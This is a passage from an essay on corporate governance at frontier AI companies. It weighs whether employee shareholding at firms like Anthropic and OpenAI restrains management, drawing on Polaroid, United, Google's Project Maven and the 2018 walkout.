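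None of these workers needed a large shareholding to restrain management. The law professor Jennifer Fan similarly argues in *Employees as Regulators* (2019) that employees of American technology companies had begun to do some of the work of regulators, because governments had left the companies largely free to write their own rules. Google's 2018 retreat from Project Maven is one of her examples.

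On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out to protest against large payments to executives accused of sexual misconduct. A week later Google stopped forcing employees to take individual harassment claims to private arbitration instead of court. Facebook made a similar change the next day. In February 2019 Google extended its change to nearly all disputes with its staff. The organisers had also called for an employee representative on the board, which Google did not grant.

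Fan's account shows that well-paid employees with company shares will sometimes oppose their managers in public. But her cases come from a period when technology companies were competing hard for staff, and employees at AI companies have had a weaker record since then. A regulator can order a company to stop, whereas employees have to persuade it or make refusing damaging to the company.

### What carries over to AI companies

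The most obvious difference is the size of each person's stake. Polaroid employees' 14 percent stake was worth about $420 million at Shamrock's $3 billion bid. About 5,800 employees, more than two thirds of the total, signed the petition, so Polaroid had at most 8,700 employees and the average stake was around $50,000. Much of that was still financed by debt. A bid 10 percent above the market price would have brought the average worker an extra $5,000 or so, little compensation for a lost job.

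An Anthropic employee with $10 million of shares would gain $1 million from the same bid. In the risky project example, this employee expects to make money even after counting a year's lost salary of $400,000. The caution that Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck found is therefore less likely at a frontier AI company, at least among staff who have not yet sold. Their interests are closer to those of outside investors, so they have a reason to support managers who raise the share price and turn against those who let it fall, whereas Polaroid's staff supported managers who protected their jobs.

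The theory also implies a weaker alliance over pay at companies this large. An Anthropic co-founder owns a little over 1 percent, less than the manager in the first example. But if a stricter pay policy added $10 billion to the company's value, that founder would gain more than $100 million. Only someone who valued a quiet life very highly would turn that down. Competition for researchers better explains Anthropic's generous pay.

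Scarce skills make AI researchers more like United's pilots than Polaroid's factory workers. The pilots won their pay rise by refusing overtime, without using their shares, because United could not quickly replace them. Researchers can also move to a rival and keep their careers, while a pilot who changes airlines usually starts again at the bottom of the seniority list. Researchers therefore have less to fear from a new boss, so they need their current managers less.

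Hansmann's argument applies better to AI companies. A company with researchers, salespeople and security staff, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars and others still waiting for their first shares to vest, has many possible conflicts among its employees. Their shared interest in the share price hides some of these conflicts, but a decision that moved money or computing power from one group to another would expose them. The divisions would matter most where staff had to vote, as Anthropic's may with Class E stock. Management can often win a majority in a large, divided group by offering some members what they want.

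Managers once put shares in friendly hands mainly to block hostile bids, but founder-held votes remove that need. A raider could buy every Class A share of Anthropic that the founders do not own and still lose the general vote. At OpenAI, no one can buy the Foundation's right to appoint directors. Because neither company needs its staff to block a hostile bid, the studies of takeover defences do little to explain why AI companies issue so much stock. They do help explain November 2023, when the threat to OpenAI's chief executive came from a charity's directors. Staff defended him as Polaroid's workers had defended their managers. Shareholders lose from such an alliance in Pagano and Volpin's model, but OpenAI's investors supported it and stood to gain from it.

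The largest gap in the older research is harm to people outside the company, because the studies measure share prices, investment, wages and productivity. Suppose an AI company releases a model early, its value rises by $20 billion, and the model helps criminals do $30 billion of damage to other people. Staff and shareholders would be richer, and by those measures the decision would be a success for employee ownership. German worker directors and American pension funds had a reason to object when managers harmed workers or investors, but little reason to speak for people outside the company.

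Fan's examples come closest, because the engineers who opposed Project Maven worried about people drones might kill. The walkout was far larger and led to a lasting change in Google's rules, but it was about how the company treated its own employees.
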